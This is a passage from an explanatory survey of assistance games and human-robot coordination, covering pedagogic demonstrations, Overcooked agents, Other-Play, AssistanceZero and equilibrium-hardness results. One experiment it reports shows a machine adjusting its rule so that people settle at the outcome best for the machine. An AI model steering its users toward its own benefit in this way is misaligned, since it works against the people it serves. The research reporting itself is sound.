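2 ∫₀^(39/88) (90 − 88θ) dθ + 51 × 10/88 = 62.489 + 5.795 = 68.284.

This fixed point is strict, meaning that either player would lower the shared payoff by changing alone, except for changes that matter only when θ is exactly at a threshold. If the human went back to the expert policy while the robot kept its reversed reading, the expected payoff would fall to 24. If the robot switched to the natural reading while the human kept her reversed policy, it would fall to 23.9. As with Ruth and Omar at café B, the two would have to change together to do better.

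| Policy pair | Expected payoff | What keeps the players there |
|---|---|---|
| The published equilibrium | 69.27 | each would lose by changing alone |
| The robot ignores the middle demonstration | 69.00 | a tie |
| Reversed meanings | 68.28 | each would lose by changing alone |

A code matches the human's three demonstrations one to one with the robot's three batches. All six possible codes are strict fixed points, including the published equilibrium and the reversed code. Of the other four, two have a payoff of 69.03 and two have a payoff of 68.53. In one of the codes with a payoff of 69.03, one of each means "make paperclips" and two paperclips mean "make 50 of each".

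The losses are small because the human makes so little herself. In the reversed code, the robot still makes nearly the right batch for every θ, and the players lose value mainly because her own two items may not be the ones she wants. If she could make 40 staples, 20 of each, or 40 paperclips, the natural code would yield 97.7 and the reversed code 78, a loss of about 20%. The reversed code would still be a strict fixed point.

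A robot that starts with the reversed reading keeps it, but one that starts from the expert policy learns the natural reading, because an expert who wants staples makes staples. The expert policy is therefore a good starting point in this game, even though it is a poor final policy.

### Instructive demonstrations on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also used simulated humans to test whether a human should depart from expert behaviour in a larger problem. In the learning phase, the human steers a robot around a grid from a starting position in the middle. In the deployment phase, the robot starts from a random position and steers itself. Each phase takes half of the available steps.

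The value of a grid square is a weighted sum of features. Each feature is strongest near a particular point and fades with distance. Both players know the features, but only the human knows the weights θ, which are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1.

The robot used a standard algorithm called maximum-entropy IRL. In effect, this looks for weights under which a good path would collect the same total of each feature as the demonstration did. Computing the human's exact best response to it would have been expensive, so the researchers used an approximation. For each possible path τ, let φ(τ) be the feature totals along the path, and let φ_θ be the totals that the robot would expect to see if the weights were θ. The human chooses the path that maximises

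φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

The first term is the reward the human earns during the demonstration. The subtracted term penalizes showing the robot feature totals that point to the wrong weights, and η sets the size of this penalty. The researchers chose η by cross-validation before the game began.

In the paper's illustration, the grid has two valuable areas. The expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns where the maximum is but little else. The instructive path goes through both areas, so the robot infers a map much closer to the true one.

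The researchers compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 random sets of weights, with 3 features and with 10. Their main measure was regret, the reward the robot loses in the deployment phase by acting on the inferred weights instead of the true ones. They also used two measures of how far the inferred weights were from the true ones. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three (p < 0.0001 for each). On the two measures of inference, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10, perhaps because fewer weights are easier to teach.

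The p-values show that the advantage is consistent across reward functions, but they don't measure its size. The simulated human also knew exactly which algorithm the robot was using, which a real teacher usually would not. The experiment covers only one further step of iterated best response, in which the human responds to the IRL robot. The robot still expects an expert and does not respond in turn.

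A follow-up experiment varied λ, which sets how close to optimal the robot expects the human to be. When λ is 0, the robot treats the human's behaviour as random and learns nothing from it. When λ is very large, the robot expects perfect behaviour. Many different weights then predict the same path, so the human cannot show which of them is correct. Regret was lowest at intermediate values, where the robot expects some mistakes and is easier to teach, even if the human makes no mistakes.

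### The pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium

Once the human starts to teach, the robot can gain by expecting to be taught. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, looked for human and robot policies that already fit each other in this way. They call the human pedagogic if she considers what the robot will learn from her actions. They call the robot pragmatic if it assumes she is doing this when it interprets those actions.

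In their version, the human sees the robot's action before choosing her own. Let Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) be the payoff that the team can expect if the state is s, the robot's belief is b, the players choose aᴴ and aᴿ, and the true parameter is θ. The human follows the softmax rule, so the probability of each of her actions is proportional to

e^(βQ(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)).

Here β is her rationality, the inverse of the τ used earlier. The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, multiplying its old probability for each θ by the probability that a human with that θ would choose aᴴ. It then chooses the action with the highest expected Q.

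These definitions are circular. Q includes future payoffs, which depend on what the robot believes after seeing aᴴ. That belief depends on how likely each kind of human was to choose aᴴ, which depends on Q. An equilibrium is a consistent solution, in which the human chooses as her Q predicts and the robot updates its belief on the assumption that she does.

The computation works backwards in time, like the dynamic-programming form of JESP. At each step, for each state and belief, it finds values of Q and a belief update that are consistent with each other, then uses them to compute the step before. In their illustration, Fisac and colleagues made this possible by dividing the robot's continuous range of beliefs into a finite grid. Because the human is only approximately rational, her strategy in the resulting equilibrium is a softened best response.

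A test of the method used a simulated kitchen called ChefWorld. A human wants to cook one of several recipes but cannot tell the robot which one. The two earn a shared reward only if they complete the recipe she wants. Both can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread.

In one example, the human wants soup, but the robot at first believes she wants salad, which needs chopped spinach. On her second turn she waits. A robot that uses ordinary IRL assumes she acts as if it already knew her goal, and it fails to infer that she wants soup. A pragmatic robot succeeds because it reasons that someone who wanted salad would have used that turn to add spinach. The human acts identically in both cases, so the results differ only because the robots interpret her actions differently.

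With four recipes and a robot that initially considers them equally likely, the computed probabilities of success were as follows.

| Human's rationality | Expert human and IRL robot | Pragmatic-pedagogic pair |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Teaching helps little when the human's actions are nearly random. At β = 5, teaching more than doubles the probability of success, and the pair does much better than an IRL robot with a perfectly rational expert. These figures assume that the human behaves exactly as the robot's model predicts.

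An assistance game may have more than one equilibrium. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a human who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Whether the robot fetches the object that matches the button or the other one, her best response is to press the button that gets her the colour she wants. The robot's best response is then to keep interpreting her presses the same way, so both conventions are equilibria, and both earn the full payoff. In the paperclip game, the reversed convention was worse because the human's signals were themselves useful objects.

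People often settle such cases by choosing the most obvious option, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Nothing in the equations for Q favors blue for blue, so Fisac and colleagues suggest that robots meant to work with people will also have to account for focal points.

### When one round is enough

Lazarski and Fisac ask when a very short sequence of best responses reaches the best possible result. The sequence starts with an expert human, H0, who acts as if alone. R1 is an IRL robot that responds to H0, H2 is a human who responds to R1, and R3 is a robot that responds to H2. This is level-k reasoning that stops at level 3. H0, R1 and H2 are more likely to choose better actions but don't always choose the best one, and the results concern the limit in which they become fully rational.

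In one example, a building task, two blocks are already in place, and the human and then the robot each add one more. The human wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correctly placed block adds 1 to the payoff, and each wrong one subtracts 1.

An expert who wants the wide shape always adds a block at the side. One who wants the tall shape can start with either block, so she adds it at the side half the time. If the robot's prior probability for the wide shape is b, then after seeing a block at the side its probability is

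2b/(1 + b).

Suppose b is 0.2. If the human adds a block at the side, the robot's probability for the wide shape rises only to 1/3, so it adds a block on top and completes the tall shape. If she adds a block on top instead, the robot is certain that she wants the tall shape and adds the one at the side. A human who wants the wide shape therefore gets the tall one whatever she does. The same is true whenever b is below 1/3, even if the robot expects the human to be more rational. Lazarski and Fisac call this robot incorrigible, because the human has no way to correct it in time.

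Here, a human who wants the wide shape earns 0 whichever block she adds, and one who wants the tall shape earns 2 whichever block she adds. Neither can gain by changing, so with exact best responses and the strict tie rule, the procedure stops immediately, with an expected payoff of 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The payoff would always be 2 if a block at the side always meant the wide shape and a block on top always meant the tall one.

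When the robot is softened, there is no longer a tie. With a rationality of 1 and the same prior, R1 follows a side block with another side block 34% of the time, and a top block with another top block 12% of the time. The human's expected payoffs are then as follows.

| The human wants | She adds a block at the side | She adds a block on top |
|---|---|---|
| the wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| the tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

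A fully rational H2 now adds a block at the side only if she wants the wide shape. R3 can therefore tell from a single block which shape she wants, and the team earns 2 with either shape, whatever the robot believed at first.

The advantage that separates the two goals can be very small. If R1's rationality is 10 instead of 1, the human gains only about 0.0025 by choosing the more informative block. A perfectly rational human still chooses it, but one who makes even occasional mistakes would barely prefer one block to the other, so the robot could infer little from her choice.

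Lazarski and Fisac prove that H2 and R3 form an optimal equilibrium if two conditions hold. First, for each goal, H2's best actions must be ones she would not choose for any other goal. Second, those actions must let the team earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start. H2 and R3 then earn as much as a team whose robot knows the goal, and no policy pair can earn more than that.

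Without these conditions, a single round may not reach an optimal pair. The paperclip game does not meet them, since three demonstrations cannot identify every value of θ, and a human near the middle gives up some value by making one of each. A single round starting from the expert policy still reaches the optimal equilibrium in this game, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

### Speakers and listeners

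Fisac and colleagues compare their robot to a listener who infers more from a remark than its literal meaning. Linguists have used iterated best response to explain how listeners do this. Michael Franke and Gerhard Jäger developed models in which a speaker and a listener start from the literal meanings of words and then respond to each other in turn.

For example, suppose a speaker knows whether Ben ate all the biscuits or only some of them, and the two possibilities are equally likely. She can say "Ben ate some" or "Ben ate all". She and the listener both receive 1 if the listener guesses correctly and 0 otherwise. "Some" is literally true in both cases, because someone who ate all the biscuits also ate some of them.

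Suppose a literal speaker picks any true sentence at random. A listener who hears "all" knows that Ben ate them all. If he hears "some", he guesses that Ben left a few, which has probability 2/3. The listener is wrong only when Ben ate them all and the speaker said "some", so the expected payoff is 0.75. The speaker's best response is to say "all" whenever it is true, which raises the payoff to 1. From then on, "some" means "some but not all", which is how people usually understand it.

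The probabilities are the same as in the building task. "Some" corresponds to the block at the side, which fits both shapes, and "all" to the block on top, which fits only one. With b = 1/2, the formula 2b/(1 + b) gives the listener's probability of 2/3.

The same obstacle appears if one case is much more likely than the other. If Ben eats all the biscuits 80% of the time, a listener who hears "some" should still guess that he ate them all. The speaker cannot change the listener's guess with either sentence, so exact best responses stop at a payoff of 0.8.

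Starting from literal meanings has the same effect as starting from an expert demonstration. A language in which "some" meant "all" and "all" meant "only some" would also be a fixed point if speakers cared only about the listener's guess. In this example, a run that starts from literal meanings does not reach that reversed language.

When signals don't directly affect the payoff, a speaker who talks at random and a listener who ignores her are also at a fixed point, like the sender who always transmitted 0 and the receiver who always guessed 0. This can't happen in the paperclip game. If the robot ignores the human and always makes 50 of each, her best response is still to make the items she prefers, and the robot can then learn something about θ from what she makes.

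## Real people as one of the two players

Iterated best response produces a policy for each player and computes the payoff they get if both follow their policies. When one player is a robot and the other is a person, engineers can install only the robot's policy. The person has never seen the policy computed for her, and she will adapt to the robot in her own way. The robot can therefore compute a best response only to a model of her.

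### Three kinds of failure

Suppose that in the café game Ruth is a robot and Omar is a person. The robot's model of him may be wrong. If its records show that he usually goes to B but he has since changed his habits, the robot will go to B and they will get 0.

Omar may also follow a different convention from the robot's. Perhaps he learned to meet an earlier robot at A, while this robot trained with a partner who always went to B. Each then plays their part of a different Nash equilibrium, and they fail to meet. A robot that used the reversed code in the paperclip game would have the same problem with a person who used the natural code.

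Or Omar may not best-respond. He may know that the robot goes to A and still walk to B one day in five out of habit, which lowers their average from 10 to 8.

These failures need different remedies. More data about Omar would correct a wrong model of him. A robot that has never played with its partner has no such data, so it needs a policy that works with many possible conventions. If people make mistakes whatever the robot does, the robot should choose a policy that loses little when they do.

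A wrong model does limited harm if it predicts payoffs well. Let J(π, ρ) be the expected payoff when the human follows policy π and the robot follows ρ. Suppose that replacing the person's real policy π with the model π̂ changes this payoff by at most ε, whatever the robot does. If ρ̂ is the robot's best response to the model and ρ′ its best response to the real person, then

J(π, ρ̂) ≥ J(π̂, ρ̂) − ε ≥ J(π̂, ρ′) − ε ≥ J(π, ρ′) − 2ε.

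The robot loses at most 2ε by relying on the model. But the model must be accurate even for robot policies that nobody has encountered yet, and the argument assumes that the person doesn't change her policy in response to the robot's.

### Overcooked

Programs that beat human experts at Go and other competitive games trained against copies of themselves or other AI agents. Training this way is fairly safe for a zero-sum game, where a human mistake only helps the program. But in a common-payoff game, a mistake hurts both players, especially if the program's strategy depends on its partner playing perfectly.

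*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for a shared reward of 20. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They used half the recordings to train a model that imitated human players, then trained an agent to play well with that model. They trained a second imitation model on the other half and used it in place of a human partner in tests.

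Agents trained by self-play, meaning with copies of themselves, scored very well with those copies. But they struggled to match even an agent that only imitated people when paired with the stand-in, as did agents from a population that had trained together. The agent trained with the human model did much better than both the self-play and population-trained agents.

The researchers then paired each of 60 people with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and roughly tied with the best alternative in the other two. Overall, it did significantly better than the agents trained by self-play (p = 0.01) and population training (p < 0.01).

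Some of the self-play agents' failures came from following conventions that their human partners didn't share. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents' strategy usually relied on both players moving in one direction for a given part of the task, so they kept colliding with people who came the other way. In another kitchen, they used only one of two pots, so an agent might wait beside it while its human partner filled the other.

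The advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the self-play agents, for example by stepping out of their way. The agent trained with the human model could not learn to exploit this flexibility, because the model never adapted to its partner.

The imitation model was also poor in two of the kitchens. When a planning program treated the model's predictions as exact, it got stuck in loops with the stand-in. Small errors in predicting actions can cause large losses, so a model that imitates people fairly well does not necessarily have a small ε.

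### Avoiding arbitrary conventions

A robot with no data about its partner can still avoid conventions that a stranger would have no reason to share. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

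Self-play settles on one of the nine levers that give a payoff of 1 when both players pull the same one. A separately trained agent probably settles on a different lever, so their expected payoff is only 1/9, or about 0.11. If both pull the odd lever, they get 0.9. This is a locally optimal equilibrium that a search for the highest payoff would reject, but the odd lever is the best choice for strangers because nothing distinguishes the other nine from one another.

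Other-Play makes an agent train with a partner whose policy has gone through a random relabelling. Let Φ be the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as exchanging two of the nine equal levers. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), while Other-Play maximises the average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all φ in Φ.

A convention that depends on the label of a particular lever scores badly under this average, and pulling the odd lever still scores 0.9.

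Hu and colleagues applied the method to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players can give each other a limited number of hints, and the maximum score is 25. Swapping the colours of the cards doesn't change the game, so the agents trained with the colours randomly swapped. The table shows average scores for a standard learning algorithm and for a version also trained to predict whether a card is playable.

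| Training | With the training partner | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Standard with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Extra task with Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The first column hides the problem completely, since all four methods score about 24 with their training partners.

In a preliminary test, 20 members of a board game club played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 with Other-Play and 9.15 with self-play. When the researchers compared games with the same deck, scores were higher with Other-Play in 15 of 20 comparisons and tied in 2. People still did much worse with it than its training partners had, and 45% of their games ended early after too many mistakes.

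Hu and colleagues also tried level-k reasoning in Hanabi, without success. The lever game shows why. Against a random partner, each ordinary lever is worth 0.1 and the odd one 0.09, so a level-1 player chooses an ordinary lever arbitrarily, and higher-level players copy that choice.

Other-Play can still leave a tie. Suppose one lever always pays 0.9 and another pays 1.8 half the time and nothing otherwise. No relabelling swaps the two levers, but both pay 0.9 on average, so two agents trained with Other-Play might choose different levers. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, prove that adding a tie-breaking rule makes the method optimal for players who can agree on a learning algorithm but not on labels. They consider this solution unsatisfying because the aim was to avoid arbitrary agreements.

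### Later studies with people

Most of the later Overcooked methods train an agent with many different partners. In fictitious co-play, researchers train several self-play agents and save copies of each at different stages of training, so that the collection includes unskilled partners. They then train a new agent to respond well to the whole collection. Training this new agent is a single approximate best-response step against a mixture of fixed policies.

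Such a collection of training partners may still leave out preferences that real people have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and cooks only tomato soup. An agent trained by fictitious co-play adds onions to her tomatoes anyway, which makes the soup worthless. Its training partners differed in their routes and skills, but they all tried to make the most profitable soup, so the agent was not prepared for a partner with other preferences.

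Researchers can also deliberately train agents for different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a study with 25 people in which only CoMeDi, an agent trained this way, beat the average of 3.25 that people scored with an expert human partner in the ring-shaped kitchen (p = 0.045). In more than half of 5,000 situations from these games, no single training convention had a probability above 50%, so people apparently do not follow one convention that designers could copy.

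Adapting to each partner does not always help. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tests an agent called TALENTS that infers its partner's strategy and adjusts to it. TALENTS did worse than a plain best response to a population of partners when it was paired with AI partners in a kitchen where neither cook can finish a soup alone. The researchers suggest that preparing for uncooperative partners is a disadvantage when both cooks must follow their roles precisely.

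*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports tests in which 40 people played one-minute games. Scores were generally lower with people than with AI partners. The researchers attribute this to differences in people's experience of the game.

Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that training one agent in many kitchens might force it to learn more general habits. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that Jha and colleagues later found that self-play across many kitchens improves play with people. But it does not remove conventions. Zhang and colleagues trained agents for a game with two goals, where both players must reach the same one. Agents trained by self-play with varied goal positions coped well with new positions but did worse with new partners.

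The CECP method first trains a collection of self-play agents in many kitchens. It then keeps those agents fixed and trains a new agent with them, again in many kitchens. The new agent must also predict what will happen next, which requires anticipating its partner's actions.

In the human study, 73 people played with six types of agent in two kitchens. CECP earned significantly more than each of the other five, although it had never trained in those kitchens and four of the others had. Participants also rated it the most adaptable. The games lasted only 200 time steps, so they provide little evidence about partners who work together for weeks.

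### AssistanceZero

In Overcooked, both players know which soups earn a reward. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a harder problem, an assistance game in which only the human knows the goal. The game is set in a version of the building game Minecraft. The human sees a blueprint of a house, and the assistant has to work out what she is building from her actions. The grid has 1,100 positions and ten types of block, including air, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players receive a reward of 1 for each correct placement or removal and −1 for each incorrect one.

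To build human models, the researchers recorded five people in 18 sessions, half alone and half with an experienced human assistant. They compared models that only pursue reward, models that imitate the recordings, and models that combine the two using a method called piKL. A piKL model looks ahead for rewarding actions but favours those that people would be likely to take. The table shows the reward-seeking models and the versions of the other two types that used all the recordings. Lower prediction error is better.

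| Human model | Error in predicting people building alone | House built after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Reward only, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The reward-only models build much faster than people and predict human actions badly. The imitation model predicts individual actions best, but its small errors accumulate and it falls behind. Laidlaw and colleagues chose piKL, which predicts nearly as well and builds at close to human speed. Assistants trained with piKL models also tended to do best when paired with other human models.

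With the human model fixed, the assistant faces a POMDP, as in JESP. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, did poorly on it. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero, the new algorithm, trains a neural network to predict the goal and the human's next actions, and plans ahead using these predictions.

The resulting assistant is an approximate best response to one fixed human model. Laidlaw and colleagues did not then compute the human's best response to the assistant, so the two may not form a Nash equilibrium. The human model had learned from sessions with a human assistant, but none with AssistanceZero.

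In simulation, the assistant built about 26% of each house and reduced the number of actions the human model took from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate the human expert built about 3% and reduced the number to 241.

Participants built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the expert.

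Participants particularly liked how the assistant learned from corrections. If someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed the others. So an assistant trained as a single best response to a realistic human model can interpret corrections sensibly, even though that model was never optimised to teach it.

### Experiments with a machine that adapts

The fixed model does not cover how people respond when the machine changes too. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) studied this in three experiments with 20 people each, reported in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*. The final version appeared in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025.

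Each participant moved a mouse or finger to choose a number h, while the machine chose a number m. The human's cost was

½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125,

and the machine's was

½m² + h² − hm.

Participants saw only a bar whose height increased with their cost, and they tried to keep the bar as short as possible. They could not see either formula or m.

For a fixed m, the human's best response is h = m/3 − 2/15, and for a fixed h, the machine's is m = h. Both conditions hold at the Nash equilibrium, where h = m = −0.2. But if the machine reacts instantly, the human can do better by anticipating its reaction. Substituting m = h makes the human's cost 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2. This is a human-led Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader chooses first and anticipates the follower's best response.

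In Experiment 1, the machine continuously adjusted m to reduce its own cost, at one of seven speeds. Participants played 14 trials of 40 seconds. At the slowest setting, the machine held m at −0.2, and people's choices matched the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest setting, it copied h immediately, and their choices matched the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium. The researchers had set m to its Nash equilibrium value in the slowest setting, so the machine did not find that equilibrium itself. But the shift shows that people took account of how the machine reacted. If they had only made small adjustments as though m were fixed, changing the machine's speed would not have changed where play settled.

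In Experiment 2, the machine set its action m from the person's action h by the rule m = Lh + c. Over each pair of 20-second trials, it changed c slightly and measured how much h moved for each unit change in m. It then computed its best rule given that response. After ten updates, play had moved towards a "consistent conjectural variations" equilibrium, in which each player's belief about the other's reactions is correct and each player's rule is optimal given that belief. In theory, L rises from 1 to 1.17, then 1.26, and approaches 1.35. The measured rules shifted significantly in this direction, but the shift in the players' actions was not significant.

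**Experiment 3.** The machine varied L itself and kept moving it in whichever direction lowered the machine's cost. With m = Lh, the part of the human's cost that is proportional to h is

(2/15 − 22L/75)h.

This equals zero when L = 5/11, so the human's best choice is h = 0. The machine also chooses 0, which minimizes its cost. After ten updates, people's choices had moved close to this outcome, called a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium. The machine's final cost did not differ significantly from its minimum, although L had not reached 5/11.

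| What the machine did | Predicted equilibrium | h and m | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held m fixed | Nash | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Copied h at once | Human-led Stackelberg | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Learned how people react | Consistent conjectural variations | 0.276, 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Adjusted its rule to lower its own cost | Reverse Stackelberg | 0, 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

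People responded nearly optimally in each experiment, but the machine's learning method determined which outcome they reached. In the third experiment, the machine led them to the outcome that was best for the machine without estimating their cost function.

The players in these experiments had different cost functions, so the results are not evidence that people get stuck when they share a goal with a machine. If the machine had shared the human's cost function, alternating best responses would have led to h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, where the cost is 0. That function is smooth and convex, so by Radner's theorem there is no worse equilibrium. In a shared-goal game with several equilibria, such as the café game, the way the machine adapts could determine which one the pair reaches.

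In an earlier experiment, reported in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) turned the Prisoner's Dilemma and a rope-pulling game into movement tasks. Pairs of people mostly ended at Nash equilibria, but one person playing both roles, one with each hand, found the cooperative solution. A single person can change both strategies together and cares about the combined result.

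### People who adapt partly or respond imperfectly

People often adapt only to what they have seen. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) describes a person and a robot clearing a table together. If the robot knocks a bin off the table, the person will move the bin next time. But she won't know to empty a heavy bottle until she has seen the robot fail to lift it.

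In one model, a robot and a human receive the same payoff, but only the robot knows the payoff table. The robot moves first, and the human best-responds according to her own table, which may be wrong. Each time the robot takes an action, the human learns that action's true payoffs with probability α.

For example, suppose a robot's safe action always earns 6. A better action earns 10 if the person responds correctly, but at first she responds wrongly and they earn 0. She learns after each failure with probability 1/2, and the robot can tell whether she has learned, so it can return to the safe action if she hasn't. Over three rounds, the safe action earns 18, while starting with the better one earns 16 on average. Over five rounds, the safe action earns 30 and starting with the better one earns 32 on average, so the robot gains by accepting an early failure to teach her.

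A robot that accounts for how the person learns when it plans can leave a locally optimal equilibrium, which iterated best response cannot do. In an experiment with people, Nikolaidis and colleagues found that their model led to significantly better teamwork than models in which the human adapts completely.

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) tested whether a robot could lead people away from a worse goal that they initially preferred. When the robot both guided people and adapted to them, 9 of 16 chose the better goal in the final trial, compared with 2 of 17 who changed goals when it only adapted to them. This approach requires the robot to know which goal is better. In an assistance game only the human knows that, so a robot that leads her away from her choice might lead her away from what she wants.

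Other people understand the game but make mistakes. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) study a robot that commits to a policy before the human responds. In one version, the human follows the softmax rule with rationality β. The best payoff the robot can reach with this human is usually lower than the best joint payoff, and never higher.

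In the climbing game, the human's mistakes can change the robot's best choice. Suppose the robot picks the row and the human sees it before picking the column. With a perfectly rational human, the robot should choose a0, which earns 11. If β is 0.1, a0 is still best but earns only about 7.8. If β is 0.02, her choices are nearly random, and a0 earns about −1.0 because she often picks the column that gives a payoff of −30. The robot should then choose a2, which earns about 3.8, even though a0 is its part of the best joint plan.

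### Whether to stop after one best response

The strongest reason to stop iterating is that the first human model can come from data, while every later one comes from an assumption about how people respond. In the Minecraft study, the models that pursued reward most effectively were the worst at predicting people. Those models built alone, without an assistant to respond to, but a computed best response would also assume that people choose optimally. And the 2ε bound no longer helps if the next human model is far from how real people behave.

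Starting from recorded behaviour also brings in conventions that people already use, and stopping after one best response keeps the robot's policy close to them. Nearly all the successful Overcooked agents described above are single best responses to a fixed model or population.

The reason to go further is that people adapt. Chasnov and colleagues' participants adjusted to the machine's rules within trials of 20 or 40 seconds, and Carroll and colleagues saw people learn their partner's habits during a game. A robot that responds only to how people behaved before they met it may miss what people could achieve once they know the robot. The ChefWorld simulations in the previous section suggest that the gain from mutual adaptation could be large, but they assume that the human follows the computed model.

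Engineers can avoid that assumption by iterating with real people. Carroll and colleagues propose recording people as they play with the current agent, retraining the human model on those recordings, and then training a new agent. An agent can also adjust to a person during use. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes a robot that keeps estimating a person's cost function while helping them move. In a typical participant's trials, the estimates settled in about 20 seconds.

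New data can correct a wrong model, but it does not help the pair escape a poor equilibrium. If the robot always goes to café B, Omar will learn to meet it there, and the next recordings will show that B is the right place to go.

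## Methods for finding better policy pairs

A designer who wants to move Omar and Ruth from café B to the better café A has to change the search, because more recordings of Omar will not move them. Several changes help, but no method can find the best policy pair quickly in every game unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong.

### Why the best equilibrium is hard to find

Gilboa and Zemel (1989), in *Nash and Correlated Equilibria*, proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game written out as a payoff table has a Nash equilibrium that gives every player at least a given amount r. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and a fast method for any NP-hard problem would solve everything in NP quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*,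 proved similar results that hold even for symmetric two-player games.

Gilboa and Zemel's proof turns a puzzle about a network of acquaintances into a game. The puzzle is whether the network contains k people who all know each other. In the game, two players each name a person. Both get 1 if the two people know each other, slightly more if they are the same person, and 0 otherwise. A player may instead bet on whom the other will name, and a correct bet earns k and makes the other player lose a large amount. To make such bets unprofitable, each player must spread their choices over at least k people. They can then reach the target payoff only if those k people all know each other.

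In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of strategies at random and tells each player only their own part, and no player gains by disobeying. This last condition is a set of linear inequalities, so a linear program can find the best correlated equilibrium quickly.

A common-payoff table also makes the question easy, because nobody can improve on the joint plan with the largest payoff. The question becomes hard again when the table is too large to write out. *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games with Common Payoffs* (Chu and Halpern, 2001) considers teams in which chance picks a state of the world, each player observes something about it, and each then acts once. Suppose two players each have 20 possible observations and two actions. If each pair of observations corresponds to one state, there are 400 states and four pairs of actions, so 1,600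 payoffs describe the whole game. But a strategy gives an action for every observation, so each player has about a million strategies and the payoff table has about a trillion cells.

Chu and Halpern proved that finding the best joint strategy from the short description is NP-hard. Their proof uses logical formulas made of clauses such as "a or b or c", in which each part is a variable or its negation. Chance picks a clause and one of its three parts. Player 1 sees only which variable that part contains, and declares the variable true or false. Player 2 sees only the clause, and names one of its parts. The players get 3 if player 2 names the part that chance picked and player 1's answer makes that part true, and 0 otherwise. The players' best expected payoff equals the largest share of clauses that can be true at once, so it is 1 exactly when the whole formula can be true.

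Iterated best response can get stuck in this game with only two clauses, "a or b or c" and "not a or d or e". Suppose player 1 declares a true and every other variable false, and player 2 names "a" in the first clause and "not a" in the second. The payoff is 1/2. If player 1 declared a false, the second clause would count instead of the first, so the payoff would stay the same. Changing the other variables wouldn't help because player 2 never names them. Player 2 gains nothing by naming d or e, because player 1 declares both false. But if player 1 also declared d true and player 2 named it in the second clause, the payoff would be 1.

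Finding the best policy pair is hard because players must act on different private observations. If both saw the state, they could choose the best pair of actions for each state separately. If there were no chance moves, they could follow the path to the highest payoff. Chu and Halpern add that essentially the same argument shows it is hard even to come within a fixed fraction of the optimum.

### Many random starts

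The simplest remedy is to run the procedure from many random starts and keep the best result. If one run reaches the best equilibrium with probability p, then k independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. In the climbing game, about 16% of random mixed starts lead to the best equilibrium when the row agent moves first, so 18 runs find it with probability above 95%. If the best payoff is 1,100 instead of 11 and both penalties are −1,000,000, the share falls to about 0.11%, and reaching the same probability takes about 2,700 runs.

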